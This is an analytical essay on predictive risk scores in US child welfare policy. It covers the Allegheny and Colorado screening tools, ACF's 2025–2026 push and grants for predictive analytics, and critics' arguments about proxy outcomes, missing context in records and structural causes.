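# More Data, Better Predictions, Better Lives? Predictive Tools as the Expected Fix in Social Policy

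## How administrative records become a score that guides a decision

Predictive risk modelling in social policy fits a statistical model to records about people to estimate each person's chance of a later event, such as entering foster care or missing a court date. A public agency then uses the estimate to help decide whom to investigate, detain, tutor or house. The records are mostly *administrative data*, the case files, benefit claims and jail bookings that public bodies create while running their services. The practice is common. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 count by which over 60% of the US population lived in places where judges had such tools for pretrial decisions. It also describes a Wisconsin system that flags pupils at risk of dropping out and a questionnaire with which many US cities ranked homeless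 people for housing.

Governments adopt these tools because they expect them to mend services that work badly. In child protection, the US Administration for Children and Families (ACF) makes the case in a short brief. ACF's *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026) moves from information that agencies already hold, to more accurate and consistent risk ratings, to better outcomes for families. Spelled out, the expectation is a chain of five claims:

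1. More records about people produce better predictions.
2. Officials who have the predictions make different decisions.
3. Those decisions send interventions (an investigation, bail, tutoring, cash) to different people.
4. The interventions help the people who now receive them.
5. The sum of these gains repairs the system.

Any of these can be true even if the next one is false. An accurate model has no effect if caseworkers ignore it, and if they follow it, a family still won't benefit from being referred to a service that doesn't work.

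Different kinds of evidence therefore bear on different links. Policy texts show what governments expect, but not whether they are right. Tests on past records measure accuracy, so they bear only on the step from records to predictions. Audits and staff interviews can show whether decisions changed. Randomised trials can track what happens to people after a decision, as can natural experiments, in which chance or an administrative rule determines who gets what. The claim about repairing whole systems is the hardest to test. Mathematical models of scarce services and experiments with reforms that rely little on prediction bear on it, because both can help assess what the same money could have achieved if spent differently.

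### From a phone call to a number

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool is the best-known example in child protection. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used it since August 2016. According to *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, a page by the county's Department of Human Services (DHS), the department had run a warehouse of linked records since 1998, and in 2014 invited proposals for making better use of them. The county and its researchers did not settle on the child abuse hotline as the place to start until mid-2015.

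When someone such as a teacher or neighbour reports a worry about a child, state law places the report in one of two classes. Allegations of abuse or severe neglect, about 17% of reports in 2015, go straight to an investigation that must begin within 24 hours. For all other reports, a call screener and a supervisor decide whether to investigate ("screen in") or not ("screen out"). They screened out 52% of these reports between 2010 and 2016. The tool is meant only for this decision. Screeners could already look up a family's history before 2016, but Allegheny County DHS's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019) explains that nobody could ensure they used it consistently. A father's recent arrest might weigh heavily in one case and go unnoticed in another.

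To build the tool, a team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology linked the county's referral and foster care records to records of jail bookings, juvenile probation, welfare benefits and behavioural health treatment, and added poverty figures by ZIP code. The team computed a history over the previous 90, 180, 365 and 548 days for every person named in a referral, including siblings, parents and the alleged perpetrator. The resulting dataset had 76,964 rows, one for each child in each referral, and more than 800 variables. The treatment records cover publicly funded services, so they don't include therapy that a parent pays for privately.

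A model also needs something to predict, and here the records fell short. The county wants to prevent harm to children, but much harm never enters any file. Deaths and near-deaths do, yet over roughly five years the team found only 21 children who suffered one more than 50 days after a call about them, far too few to fit a model. Official findings of maltreatment had no consistent meaning for the discretionary class of reports. So the team chose two *proxy outcomes*, recorded events that stand in for the thing policy cares about:

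- for a child whose referral the county screened out, a new referral within two years;
- for a child whose referral the county screened in, removal from home into foster care within two years.

The *base rate* of an event is how common it is in the whole group. Across all referred children, 49% had a new referral within two years and 9% entered foster care. People disagree about whether either event is a fair stand-in for harm. Glaberson (2026), of Georgetown Law's privacy centre, argues that both may measure the system's conduct more than danger at home. On the other side, Allegheny County DHS says in its *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) that a judge decides on removal and that every party has a lawyer.

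Fitting the model means finding the weight for each variable so that the weighted sum, converted into a probability, best matches what happened in past cases. The team first dropped variables with a weak statistical link to the outcome, then re-estimated the model on 50 random samples and kept the 112 variables whose link to the outcome was consistent across them. The team described its cut-offs as rather arbitrary. It estimated the weights on 70% of the cases and checked the predictions on the other 30%. The weights don't identify causes. A variable can get a large weight because it is correlated with another factor that affects the outcome, and a real cause can be dropped because another variable already provides the same information.

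The last step turns probabilities into a *risk score*. The team ranked the predictions and divided them into twenty equal bands, so that a 20 marks the top 5% and a 1 the bottom 5%. A screener enters the details of the call and gets a single number for the whole referral, which is the highest score that any child received on either model. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with two children. The older scores 12 for removal and 15 for re-referral, and the younger scores 7 and 11, so the screener sees 15. Here the 15 stands for the chance of another call about the older child, but a 15 could also have stood for the chance of foster care.

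Workers still decide whether to investigate, within limits. The default is to investigate when the removal score is above a threshold. A supervisor who disagrees can override the default but must document the override. Investigators do not receive the score.

The county replaced this first version in December 2018. Vaithianathan and colleagues dropped the re-referral model, partly because its high scores could reflect custody disputes in which relatives call repeatedly, and partly because referral is the most racially disproportionate stage of the process. The second version predicts only removal. If the score is above 17 and the referral includes a child aged 16 or younger, the default is to investigate, which applies to 24% of referrals. If the score is low and no child is under 12, the tool recommends screening the referral out, which applies to 4%. For the other 72%, the screener gets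 a score without a recommendation.

The list of records also changed. Birth records and the current allegations were added. Benefit records and most of the behavioural health fields were dropped because the source systems had changed and their data no longer matched the data used to build the model. Each linked database is another source that can change after a model is built, and plans for data expansion (collecting or linking more records in the hope of better policy) have to account for this.

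### The Colorado tools

Vaithianathan's group later built similar tools in Colorado, starting in 2019 with Douglas County, a wealthy suburb of Denver. These tools drew on fewer kinds of record than Allegheny's but covered more children. Allegheny had its own data warehouse, while *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues, 2019) used the state's child welfare and benefits systems, with 221,519 child-referral records from Douglas and neighbouring counties. The group tested four proxy outcomes, re-referral and removal over one year and over two, and chose removal within two years of a screened-in referral. A method that combines many small decision trees predicted best, but the group chose LASSO, a form of regression that sets the weights of unhelpful variables to zero, because it was easier to run and interpret.

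A second, larger Colorado county, which the paper does not name, then adopted a tool of the same design. Grimon and Mills (2026) tested it there in a randomised trial, reported in *Better Together*. The tool's model drew on about 500,000 child-referrals from 2010 to 2014 and several hundred variables, and most of its predictive power came from the household's past dealings with child protection. The score summarised the family's history but did not take into account the allegation in the current call, so staff had to supply all the information about the present situation.

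Each weekday morning, teams of about five workers met to go through the new referrals. One person read out the full allegation, another looked up the score for each child, and the team talked until it reached a unanimous decision. Teams did not have to consult the tool. Training stressed cases in which the score should not settle the matter. State law requires an investigation of a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the child has no history and a low score. A long history and a high score should not lead to an investigation if the new allegation does not meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect. Douglas County was more cautious, and its teams reached a decision before they saw the score.

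### How to read a score

In the trial county, the model predicted that child protection would remove fewer than 0.5% of children with a score of 1 from their homes within two years, 14% of those with a score of 15, and 48% of those with a score of 20, the highest possible. If the model is right, 86 of every hundred children with a score of 15 and 52 of every hundred with a score of 20 will not be removed in that time.

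A score of 15 out of 20 sounds worse than the risk it represents, because people tend to read the score as an amount when it is a rank. Moving from 15 to 20 raises the score by a third but more than triples the risk. The screen displayed the probability in a corner, but as far as Grimon and Mills could tell, the teams discussed only the score.

When an event is uncommon, a model can sort people well by risk and still flag a group in which most never experience it. In the development data for Allegheny's first version, 22% of referrals in the mandatory screen-in class, the highest, led to foster care within two years, compared with about 2% in the lowest class. Nearly four in five referrals in the highest class therefore did not lead to removal in that period.

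The usual summary of accuracy for yes-or-no events is the *AUC* (area under the curve). It is the chance that the model gave a higher score to a randomly chosen child who was later removed than to a randomly chosen child who was not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The Colorado trial county's model and Allegheny's second version both had an AUC of about 0.76, so they order roughly three in four such pairs correctly. The AUC measures only this ordering, not how many flagged children will go on to have the event. It is also easy to overstate. The developers first reported about 0.77 for removal in Allegheny's first version, and Allegheny County DHS later corrected this to 0.70. Some siblings had been split between the data used to fit the model and the data used to test it, so the model was partly tested on families it had already been fitted to.

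When an outcome is an amount, such as an exam mark or months in work, researchers use *R²*, the share of the variation in the outcome that the predictions explain. Suppose that predicting the class average mark for every pupil gives squared errors that add up to 100. If a model's predictions reduce that total to 80, its R² is 0.2. An R² of 0 means the predictions are no better than the average, and 1 means every prediction is exact.

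### Risk is not benefit

None of these measures shows whether an investigation would help a child. Answering that requires the *treatment effect*, the difference an intervention makes to a person's outcome. Liu and colleagues distinguish risk from benefit using the standard notation of causal inference. Let X be what the records contain about a child, Y(0) the outcome if nobody visits, and Y(1) the outcome if someone does. When Y is a harm, the child's risk is the expected value of Y(0) given X, and the benefit of a visit is the expected value of Y(0) − Y(1) given X. But nobody ever observes both outcomes for the same child.

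The child at higher risk is not always the one a visit would help more. Suppose an agency can visit only one of two children. Mia has a 40% chance of serious injury without a visit and 38% with one, because her family has already had many visits and another would do little about the problem. Theo's chance is 20% without a visit and 8% with one, because a caseworker would get his mother into treatment she doesn't know about. If the agency goes by risk score, it will visit Mia. Over a hundred such pairs, visiting the children like Mia would prevent about two injuries, while visiting the children like Theo would prevent about twelve. Predicting risk more accurately would not help, since the model's estimates of both risks are already exact.

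The Allegheny and Colorado scores are even further from measuring benefit than this, because the developers did not have a clean measure of Y(0) either. A true baseline would need a group of families the agency left alone, and Allegheny County DHS acknowledges that no such data exist in child protection. The developers trained the removal model on children the county had already investigated, so strictly speaking it estimates the chance of foster care *after* an investigation, for the kind of child past screeners chose to investigate.

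There are still decent reasons to rank by risk. Many people think that help should go first to whoever is worst off, even if someone else would gain more, and where the children in most danger are also the ones a visit helps most, ranking by risk and ranking by benefit pick the same children. Risk is also much easier to estimate than benefit. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) found that ranking by risk tended to do better than handing out help at random, and that real datasets could hold too little information to estimate treatment effects reliably. When the researchers simulated more accurate estimates, ranking by benefit did better than ranking by risk, unless policymakers had an extremely strong preference for helping high-risk people regardless of the gain.

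That result is partly an argument for collecting more data, but only data of a particular kind would help. Past screeners decided whom to investigate partly on what they heard over the phone, much of which never reached the database, so comparing investigated children with the rest mixes the effect of the visit with the reasons for it. Linking another set of benefit or jail records would do little to separate the two. Randomly assigning some of the borderline visits would separate them directly, even in a county with sparse records.

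## What government plans promise from more data

The US federal government set out the expectation in a series of documents between November 2025 and August 2026. The first was *Fostering the Future for American Children and Families* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order that President Trump signed on 13 November 2025. It gives the Secretary of Health and Human Services 180 days to start modernising child welfare. In the opening, the president says that children stay in foster care for years, caseworkers have too much to do, information systems are old, and some places turn away foster parents over their religious beliefs.

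The order requires the Secretary to improve how state data are collected and published, including data on children's safety and well-being, and to promote newer information systems. The Secretary must also expand states' use of "predictive analytics and tools powered by artificial intelligence". The order lists three purposes for these tools: recruiting and keeping foster parents, matching them with children, and sending federal money where it does the most good. Estimating a family's risk of abuse is not one of them. Finally, the Secretary must publish a yearly scorecard that rates each state on outcomes such as child injuries, deaths and time spent in foster care.

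The order contains no argument for any of the five links in the chain from records to a repaired system, which is normal for an executive order because it is a set of instructions. The scorecard comes closest to a test, since it would show whether deaths or long stays fell in a given state, but not whether a predictive tool contributed.

The order asks for more data, but it also tells the Secretary to drop reporting requirements that cost a lot and yield little. Alex Adams, the assistant secretary who runs ACF, wants states to report fewer data points, but ones that are more informative about children's safety. In StateScoop's *Why don't more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?*, Adams complains that the state data ACF works with are about two years out of date. This delay is a problem for people who set national policy, but faster federal reporting would do little for the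 accuracy of a hotline tool, which uses an agency's own case records.

### From recruiting foster parents to scoring families

In December 2025 ACF brought 21 state and local agencies together to hear about predictive risk models. According to StateScoop, only four of the states present (California, Colorado, Oregon and Pennsylvania) had counties that used them. In its issue brief of 5 March 2026, ACF lists seven uses for prediction, starting with hotline screening and the oversight of open investigations. Recruiting foster parents and matching them with children, which the president had asked for, come last. ACF says the uses "include or could include" these seven, so readers can't tell which ones any agency has tried.

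The stated purpose kept widening. In May 2026, ACF's *ACF Marks 180 Days of Action* (2026) described the December meeting as a discussion of how prediction could reduce the number of children entering foster care. Later that month, in the press release *ACF Announces $6 Million for States to Pilot Predictive Analytics* (2026), ACF said that the order directs it to expand predictive analytics "to improve outcomes for children and families". The order's own wording is much narrower. (The release also dates the meeting to December 2024 and the brief to March 2025, which would put both before the order. The brief's own page has the right dates.)

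There is a fair case for the extension, because the order's scorecard counts unnecessary entries into foster care as well as injuries and deaths, and hotline decisions affect all of these. FREOPP (2026), a think tank that supports the tools, says most jurisdictions that adopt a model start at intake because early decisions can have large consequences. But the two uses carry different risks. A bad match can unsettle a child already in care, while a bad hotline score can send an investigator to a family that has done nothing wrong or leave a child in danger at home. Evidence that a model helps with matching doesn't show that it helps with hotline decisions, or the reverse.

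The most specific promise is also in the press release, where ACF says prediction can help it reach its goal of one available foster home for every child in foster care. Agencies could identify low-risk families and safely divert them, which would reduce unnecessary entries into care. They could also flag high-risk cases so that children who "truly need placement receive it quickly". The first use would lower the number of children in care and the second could raise it, but ACF does not estimate either effect.

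The first effect may well be small. If a county screened out a thousand more referrals like those in the lowest risk class of Allegheny's original tool, where about 2% led to foster care, it would avoid at most about twenty placements, and some of those children may have needed placement. It would also spare hundreds of families an investigation, which is a real gain and probably a better argument for the tools than the foster-home ratio.

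### The grants

In the grant notice *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026), ACF invited state, territorial and tribal agencies to compete for about ten awards of up to $600,000 each over three years. *ACF Awards $6 Million to 10 Jurisdictions* (2026), a page dated 13 August on OFA Peer TA, a federal site for staff who run cash welfare, lists the recipients as Indiana, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey, North Carolina, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation.

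ACF chose the 10 jurisdictions from 21 applications and expected their projects to begin on 30 September, according to StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions*. Some projects will sort hotline calls by risk, while others will work on foster placements or on cutting paperwork. A larger sum may come from the federal government's existing support for state technology, which covers half of certain costs with no fixed limit. Adams urged states to use that money for predictive models now instead of waiting for another round of grants.

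ACF describes the projects as a "proving ground for implementation and future replication" across the country. The notice lists five objectives for the programme: better decision-making, better integrated data, lasting analytic capacity, public trust, and staff use of the tools. Reviewers also had to consider how each project would improve outcomes for families, but the five objectives include no such outcome.

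ACF also requires funding recipients to develop or strengthen data integration, which includes linking the agency's case system to "other relevant data". The notice contains no evidence that the extra records would make predictions more accurate. Two months earlier, ACF had promoted the models partly by saying that they use information agencies already hold.

| Link in the chain | Executive order | Issue brief | Press release | Grant notice |
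|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. More records improve predictions | Assumed | Not claimed; ACF argues that models beat manual tools on existing records | Assumed | Assumed; data linking is a requirement |
| 2. Predictions change decisions | Assumed | Argued, from consistency and speed | Assumed | Treated as work for recipients to do |
| 3. Interventions go to different people | Assumed | Assumed | Argued, for low-risk and high-risk families | Assumed |
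| 4. The interventions help them | Assumed | Argued, by reference to trials | Assumed | Assumed |
| 5. The gains repair the system | Assumed; the scorecard would track results | Assumed | Asserted, as progress towards the foster-home ratio | Assumed |

Only the brief offers support for the fourth link. In it, ACF says that randomised trials and other comparative studies indicate that the tools "have the potential to improve child safety", save time and reduce disparities. This is the right kind of evidence, because a trial that follows children after a decision tests the score and the agency's response together. A good result would therefore support links two to four without separate proof of each, though it would not show that the agency needed more records.

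The notice requires much less of the new projects. Reviewers could award up to 120 points, including 40 for organisational capacity, 25 for the applicant's approach and 10 for evaluation. An agency could get another 10 by joining, or promising to join, A Home for Every Child, ACF's campaign on the foster-home ratio. For evaluation, reviewers looked at how applicants would monitor their activities, measure outcomes and manage data. ACF did not ask for a comparison group of similar families whose cases staff would handle without the tool, though applicants could propose one. Applicants had to state what share of the budget would go to evaluation, but ACF set no minimum.

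Recipients must also keep checking the model's weights and risk thresholds. These checks can show that a model has become less accurate, but not whether families benefit from its use. ACF scored applicants on their experience with "ethical and equity considerations", and its brief lists smaller racial disparities among the benefits of prediction. Yet the notice bars recipients, as far as the law allows, from spending the money on research related to diversity, equity and inclusion. It's unclear whether a state could use its grant to study how the tool affects Black and white families differently.

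ACF told StateScoop that it would track the pilots alongside data from A Home for Every Child. That will make results available quickly, but it will be hard to learn much from them. All fifty states have joined the campaign, so states without a grant are also trying to raise the number of foster homes per child. If that ratio rises in Ohio, the cause could be the predictive tool, a recruitment drive, or looser licensing rules, and a $600,000 project is a small part of what a state spends on such efforts. Randomly assigning hotline teams or supervisors to get the score would give a much clearer answer, and the notice would allow that.

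### The case for the tools

Supporters point out that someone has to judge the risk to a child anyway. Most US agencies use manual tools, in which a worker goes through a fixed set of questions with fixed weights. According to ACF, these take a long time to complete, are open to error and influence, and have "minimal predictive accuracy". The grant notice adds that there isn't enough evidence that such tools work, and that professional judgement alone is prone to error, especially where caseloads are large and staff turnover is high. A model gives the same history the same score every time, and workers don't have to fill in an extra form.

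Erin Dalton, who directs Allegheny County's Department of Human Services, told StateScoop, "The gut isn't just that good at this". The county similarly argues in *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* that the tools must be compared with the alternatives. An imperfect model can still be worth using if it is better than what it replaces.

The second part of the case concerns records that nobody has time to read. A family in trouble often deals with several public services, each with its own files. On the day ACF published its brief, Perrin argued in *Flying blind on child welfare data* that the available data had grown far beyond what people can process. In *Recognize*, Rau Brodsky (2026), a former deputy secretary of Louisiana's child welfare department, writes that when a child dies, reviewers too often find that the agency had been in contact with the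 family before. There were earlier reports, police calls or emergency room visits, none of which looked serious enough alone. On this view, an agency that leaves such records unused has also made a choice, one that may harm children.

Supporters also answer the worry about surveillance, arguing that workers who can recognise a low-risk family have a reason to leave it alone. They add that scores are recorded, so a supervisor can see afterwards which high-risk reports staff screened out. Rau Brodsky reports that a tool for supervisors in Los Angeles County "has been associated with" a 23% reduction in child deaths and near-deaths, and cites a trial in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, that found fewer repeat referrals. The Los Angeles result is weaker evidence than the trial because it is an association over time in one county.

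This is a serious argument, and it does not depend on the claim that more data will fix child protection. An agency could accept all of it and build a model from the files it already has.

How much a state would gain depends on what its workers do now. Adams wrote to StateScoop that for too long workers had made these decisions "using individual judgement and experience alone", but his agency's brief says that most agencies use manual tools. Allegheny had no structured risk assessment before its predictive tool, so its results are evidence about adding a model to unaided judgement. A state that already uses a questionnaire might gain less if the questionnaire is decent, or more if it misleads staff.

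Past tragedies are weaker evidence for combining records than they seem. A reviewer who works backwards from a death will nearly always find warning signs, but the same signs may be in the files of many children who came to no such harm. The Allegheny team found 21 children who had died or nearly died. Even if all of them had a long history of referrals, thousands of other children in its data could have had one too. Combining records helps only if the combined pattern is much rarer among children who are safe, and a case review can't establish that because it doesn't include them.

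The records may also not be ready to use. In June 2026 the health department published a much gloomier account of the same information systems, *Child Welfare Technology System Implementation Shows Minimal Progress*. Adams, Inman and colleagues (2026) examined the systems that states have been building under federal rules since 2016, and wrote that in many states data are "fragmented, difficult to access in real time, and underutilized in decision-making". States and the federal government had claimed over $2.2 billion for the work by February 2026, 85% of it for keeping old systems running. Only about 10% of the 41 new systems were fully operational. Nebraska, which later won one of the prediction grants, had no active project.

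The two accounts are compatible. A model can run on an old database, as long as someone can extract the right fields and the developers interpret them correctly. Dalton told StateScoop that in her experience many states worry that their data are too poor, when the ability to share data between agencies matters more. But developing that ability takes money and time. Idaho, the first state with a fully operational new system, needed just over three years to put it in place and launched its statewide predictive model afterward.

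New systems may be worth having for reasons other than prediction. Adams and colleagues expect them to reduce the time workers spend on documentation and to improve coordination between agencies, and neither benefit requires a risk score. But if a state replaces its case system and introduces a predictive model in the same year, and children then do better, a simple before-and-after comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from the new case system.

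### What the supporters themselves warn about

None of these supporters claims that prediction is enough. Route Fifty's *HHS wants states to use more predictive analytics in child welfare* (2026) describes an internal ACF report, which concludes that the benefits of better data and risk assessment outweigh the risks but that the tools cannot replace a strong workforce. Agencies also need feedback on whether the tools work and openness about how they work. Linda Spears, who leads the Child Welfare League of America, told Route Fifty that a tool can be useful but "will not fix all of the things that contribute to poor decisionmaking".

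Rau Brodsky says prediction is no "silver bullet" and lists problems it cannot make up for, including too few staff, poor supervision, a lack of prevention services and court delays. Mathematica's *Predictive analytics in child welfare* (2026) advises agencies to begin with the decision they want to improve, since a technically strong model can fail if it addresses the wrong problem. Mathematica is a research firm that sells help with such projects, so it is unlikely to be biased against them.

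If these cautions are right, more data and better predictions will improve lives only under certain conditions. If a county has no drug treatment places, a more accurate score may help its workers identify parents who need treatment, but they still can't provide it. The grant programme does little about this. It pays for models, data systems, training and monitoring, and none of its four required activities is a service for families.

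### Earlier plans in the United States and Britain

The hopes of 2026 go back at least a decade. Congress created a commission to find ways of ending deaths from child abuse and neglect, and its final report, *Within Our Reach* (2016), urged states to study the deaths of the previous five years and use what they learned to find the children most at risk now. The commission also wanted agencies to share records in real time. A year later, ASPE's *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare*, written by the research organisation MITRE for the federal health department, described agencies that hoped to use data for "dramatic improvements to child welfare practice". Agencies might start this work after what MITRE called "an unfortunate event", or because someone had told them to improve a particular metric.

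Federal prison policy went further in connecting the prediction to a response. The First Step Act of 2018 required the attorney general to create a system for assessing prisoners' needs and risk of reoffending. The Justice Department released the tool, known as PATTERN, in 2019. It estimates a person's chance of reoffending within three years of release, as measured by a new arrest or a return to federal custody. Under the act, prison staff must use the assessment to assign programmes, and eligible prisoners who take part earn credits towards earlier release or transfer out of prison. Those at low or minimum risk can earn credits faster, while those in higher risk categories generally can't use theirs without special approval.

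Congress therefore wrote the third link into law and addressed the fourth by requiring evidence-based programmes. The child welfare grants leave both links to the recipients. The prison law also shows that one score can serve conflicting purposes. The law uses it to direct programmes to the prisoners who most need to change and to reserve the easiest route out of prison for those who least need to.

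British governments have expected more from sharing records than from scoring people. The Crime and Disorder Act 1998 gave public bodies the power to pass information to the police, councils, probation services and health authorities in order to reduce crime. In 2000, eight-year-old Victoria Climbié was murdered in London although several services had been in contact with her. Lord Laming's public inquiry found that they had missed repeated chances to save her. The Children Act 2004 allowed ministers to create ContactPoint, a national database that would show which professionals were working with each child in England. A new government closed the database in 2010.

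The idea returned in the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act, which ministers introduced as a bill in December 2024. The Act creates a duty to share information relevant to a child's safety or welfare, and provides for a single identifying number so that services can match their records. Neither measure requires a predictive model. The expected benefit comes from a social worker or teacher who sees the whole file and acts on it. This is Rau Brodsky's argument about the full picture, with a person in place of the algorithm. It likewise holds only if the person recognises the danger and there is something useful to do about it.

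Texts like these show what officials are willing to promise and fund. They are less reliable on what officials believe in private, since officials may have discussed a link for hours before leaving it out of a short brief. MITRE wrote of dramatic improvements in 2017 and ACF of better outcomes in 2026, but finding out whether children were any safer in the years between requires data on the children themselves.

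## Arguments that prediction cannot deliver reform, and the replies

Critics of predictive tools object to different steps in using records to reform a system. Some think the models predict the wrong event. Others think that even a perfect prediction would not tell officials what to do, or that the trouble lies in poverty and law, which a score cannot change. Most of these arguments combine factual claims with moral claims about what the state owes people, and evidence alone could overturn only the factual ones. It helps to label each premise as factual or moral, because a reader may accept one kind and reject the other.

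### Predicting the agency instead of the harm

Allegheny's developers trained their models on new referrals and removals because they had almost no records of harm itself. In a keynote address in June 2026, Glaberson questioned whether such a tool measures danger at all. Her argument runs roughly like this:

1. A score should guide a decision about danger to a child only if it measures that danger. (Moral)
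2. No agency can record danger directly, so developers train models on what agencies did, such as removing a child. (Empirical)
3. What agencies do depends on poverty, race and reporting habits as well as on danger. (Empirical)
4. So the score measures how the agency is likely to behave, and it should not guide the decision.

A call screener needs to know whether a child is at serious risk at home today. According to Glaberson, the Allegheny tool instead estimates the chance that someone will report the family again or that the child welfare system will separate it. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, describe the same substitution in courts, hospitals and hiring. Judges use COMPAS to gauge the risk of crime, but its developers can count only arrests and missed court dates. ImpactPro, software that picks patients for extra medical care, predicts what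 patients will cost, so people who struggle to get treatment can look healthier than they are.

Better data can make this problem worse. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 1,000 children, of whom 50 are in danger. The agency removes 40 of the 50 in both places, but in the poorer neighbourhood it also removes 60 children whose parents merely lack money for heating or childcare. A model trained on these removals will estimate the average risk at 10% in the poorer neighbourhood and 4% in the other, although 5% of children are in danger in both. Adding benefit records would help the model tell the two neighbourhoods apart, which would probably raise its AUC for removal without improving its predictions of danger.

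Defenders can answer that nobody at a hotline observes danger directly. A screener without a score also relies on signs, and has learned what they mean partly from the agency's past decisions. A proxy outcome can be useful without matching the harm exactly, as long as the two are related. Removal, which needs a judge's approval, is surely related to harm to some degree. Researchers can test how closely by comparing the scores with an event that the agency doesn't control, such as hospital treatment for an injury.

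This is a good reply to the conclusion that the score should play no part, but it doesn't answer the objection to the usual accuracy figures. A high AUC for removal shows that the model predicts the agency's decisions well. If the agency removes too many poor children, the model can be very accurate and still be predicting mistaken removals. Liu and colleagues suggest that agencies consider collecting data on the outcome they care about when their records lack it, but warn that the social harm of tracking individuals can be extreme. The obvious way to fix a bad proxy is therefore to collect more data, which means watching the same families more closely.

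### What the records leave out

A related complaint is about the inputs. Okidegbe (2022), in *Discredited Data*, points out that developers build pretrial algorithms entirely from the records of the police, pretrial services agencies and the courts. Glaberson (2024), in *The Epistemic Injustice of Algorithmic Family Policing*, makes a similar point about child protection and adds a moral charge. *Epistemic injustice*, a term she takes from political philosophy, is the wrong people suffer when others discredit them as holders of knowledge. Together the two make this argument:

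1. Administrative data contain what agencies noticed about people, and they contain most about people who are poor or heavily policed. (Empirical)
2. They leave out most of what those people know about their own lives. (Empirical)
3. More records from the same agencies will not fill the gap. (Empirical)
4. People are entitled to count as sources of knowledge about their own families. (Moral)
5. So scores built on these records mislead officials and wrong the people they describe.

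Glaberson traces the habit to the "scientific charity" movement of the late 1800s, which taught caseworkers to assume that poor people were unreliable witnesses. She thinks algorithms extend it in five ways. Officials present the system's own past conduct as a danger in the home, which she calls algorithmic gaslighting. Families who know the state is watching become less free to think and live in their own way. Data scientists become the authorities, while parents and even caseworkers become mere sources of information. Agency staff interpret the results punitively, in ways that confirm what they already believed. The public has less chance to argue about policy once that policy is built into a model.

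In *The Limits of Data* (Issues in Science and Technology), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen explains why the gaps are hard to close. Data have to make sense to strangers, so whoever records them must strip out the context that only insiders share. In written comments, a teacher can respond to what a student was trying to do in an essay. Letter grades lose that detail, but a university can average thousands of them. The categories also reflect somebody's interests. The international system for classifying causes of death has separate entries for falls from a chair, a bed, a wheelchair and a commode, but only "cliff" and "other" for falls in the natural world. Similarly, a benefits database may have a field for missed appointments but none for the cancelled bus that caused one.

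One reply is that people can restore the missing context, as the Colorado screening teams did when they discussed each new allegation. Another is that stripped-down data let outsiders catch an institution at fault, because ten thousand coded decisions can reveal a pattern in how caseworkers treat Black families that a single case would do little to prove. *Aggregation at the Bottom* describes people in heavily policed communities combining datasets for this kind of purpose.

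Okidegbe would accept part of this, because *Discredited Data* still proposes building algorithms, but on knowledge from the communities that the courts affect most. A Chicago trial described in *Aggregation at the Bottom* suggests one way to compare community knowledge with police data. Researchers offering jobs and therapy to men at high risk of gun violence recruited some through an algorithm that used police data and others through local outreach workers, who referred men they judged to be in most danger. But Nguyen's point implies that Okidegbe's remedy is harder than it sounds, because an outreach worker's knowledge of a young man loses much of its value when it becomes a tick in a database.

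The claim that more of the same records will leave the same gaps holds up well, and it counts against the hope that linking enough files will give officials complete information. The moral claim holds up too, but it isn't specific to algorithms. On Glaberson's own account, caseworkers were discounting parents a century before predictive models existed, so removing the score would not make caseworkers listen to them. Giving parents a right to see, correct and answer what is in the file would do more to get them heard, and a county could grant that right with or without a predictive tool.

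### Individuals and institutions

The *structural critique* holds that the problem lies in poverty, law or institutions, which scoring individuals leaves untouched. Green (2020), in *The False Promise of Risk Assessments*, develops it for the criminal courts, and other writers have extended it to child protection:

1. Poverty, law and the design of institutions cause most of the harm that reformers want to end. (Empirical)
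2. Scores sort individuals and leave those causes in place. (Empirical)
3. Scores also make existing practice look objective, which weakens the demand for larger changes. (Empirical)
4. Reform should aim to replace prisons and family separation with other ways of keeping people safe. (Moral)
5. So risk scores cannot deliver reform, and they may delay it.

Green openly evaluates reforms by the moral standard of the prison abolition movement, a long-term project to build alternatives that would make prisons unnecessary. By that standard, a tool that helps judges jail the right people more consistently is not a success.

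The first factual argument is that predictive tools may not be objective. Officials decide what counts as risk, collect many of the inputs, set the thresholds and choose how to respond, and politics can influence each step. After several defendants whom New Jersey courts had released on gun charges were rearrested, the attorney general's office successfully pressed the courts to change the state's tool so that it would recommend detention for everyone facing those charges, whatever their predicted risk. In 2017 US Immigration and Customs Enforcement changed its own tool to recommend detention in every case.

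Green also argues that scoring individuals encourages remedies aimed at individuals. Officials can use a list of high-risk defendants to decide whom to lock up, but the list doesn't show why so many people in some places are high-risk, or that better access to housing, health care and work might lower the risk for everyone there.

In child protection, the argument is mostly about neglect, which was alleged in three-quarters of US reports in 2019. Glaberson contends that agencies often mistake poverty for neglect. She quotes the legal scholar Dorothy Roberts, who wrote in 2002 that the public had tried to absolve itself of its obligation to poor families by calling the results of welfare reform "child neglect" and blaming mothers. She also draws on J. Khadijah Abdurahman, who has written about predictive analytics in New York City's children's services and warns that disputes over the effects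 of particular tools can obscure "the core structural issues at work". Abdurahman also urges researchers to study investigations as well as removals, because investigations affect far more families.

People on the right make some of the same points. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, argues that predictive models leave bias in place and make it respectable by giving it "the mantle of empirical science". This is close to Green's claim about objectivity, and a person can hold it without wanting to abolish anything. The foundation adds that prediction blurs the distinction between families in need and families at risk. If a parent's use of public services raises the family's risk score, asking for help makes the family look dangerous.

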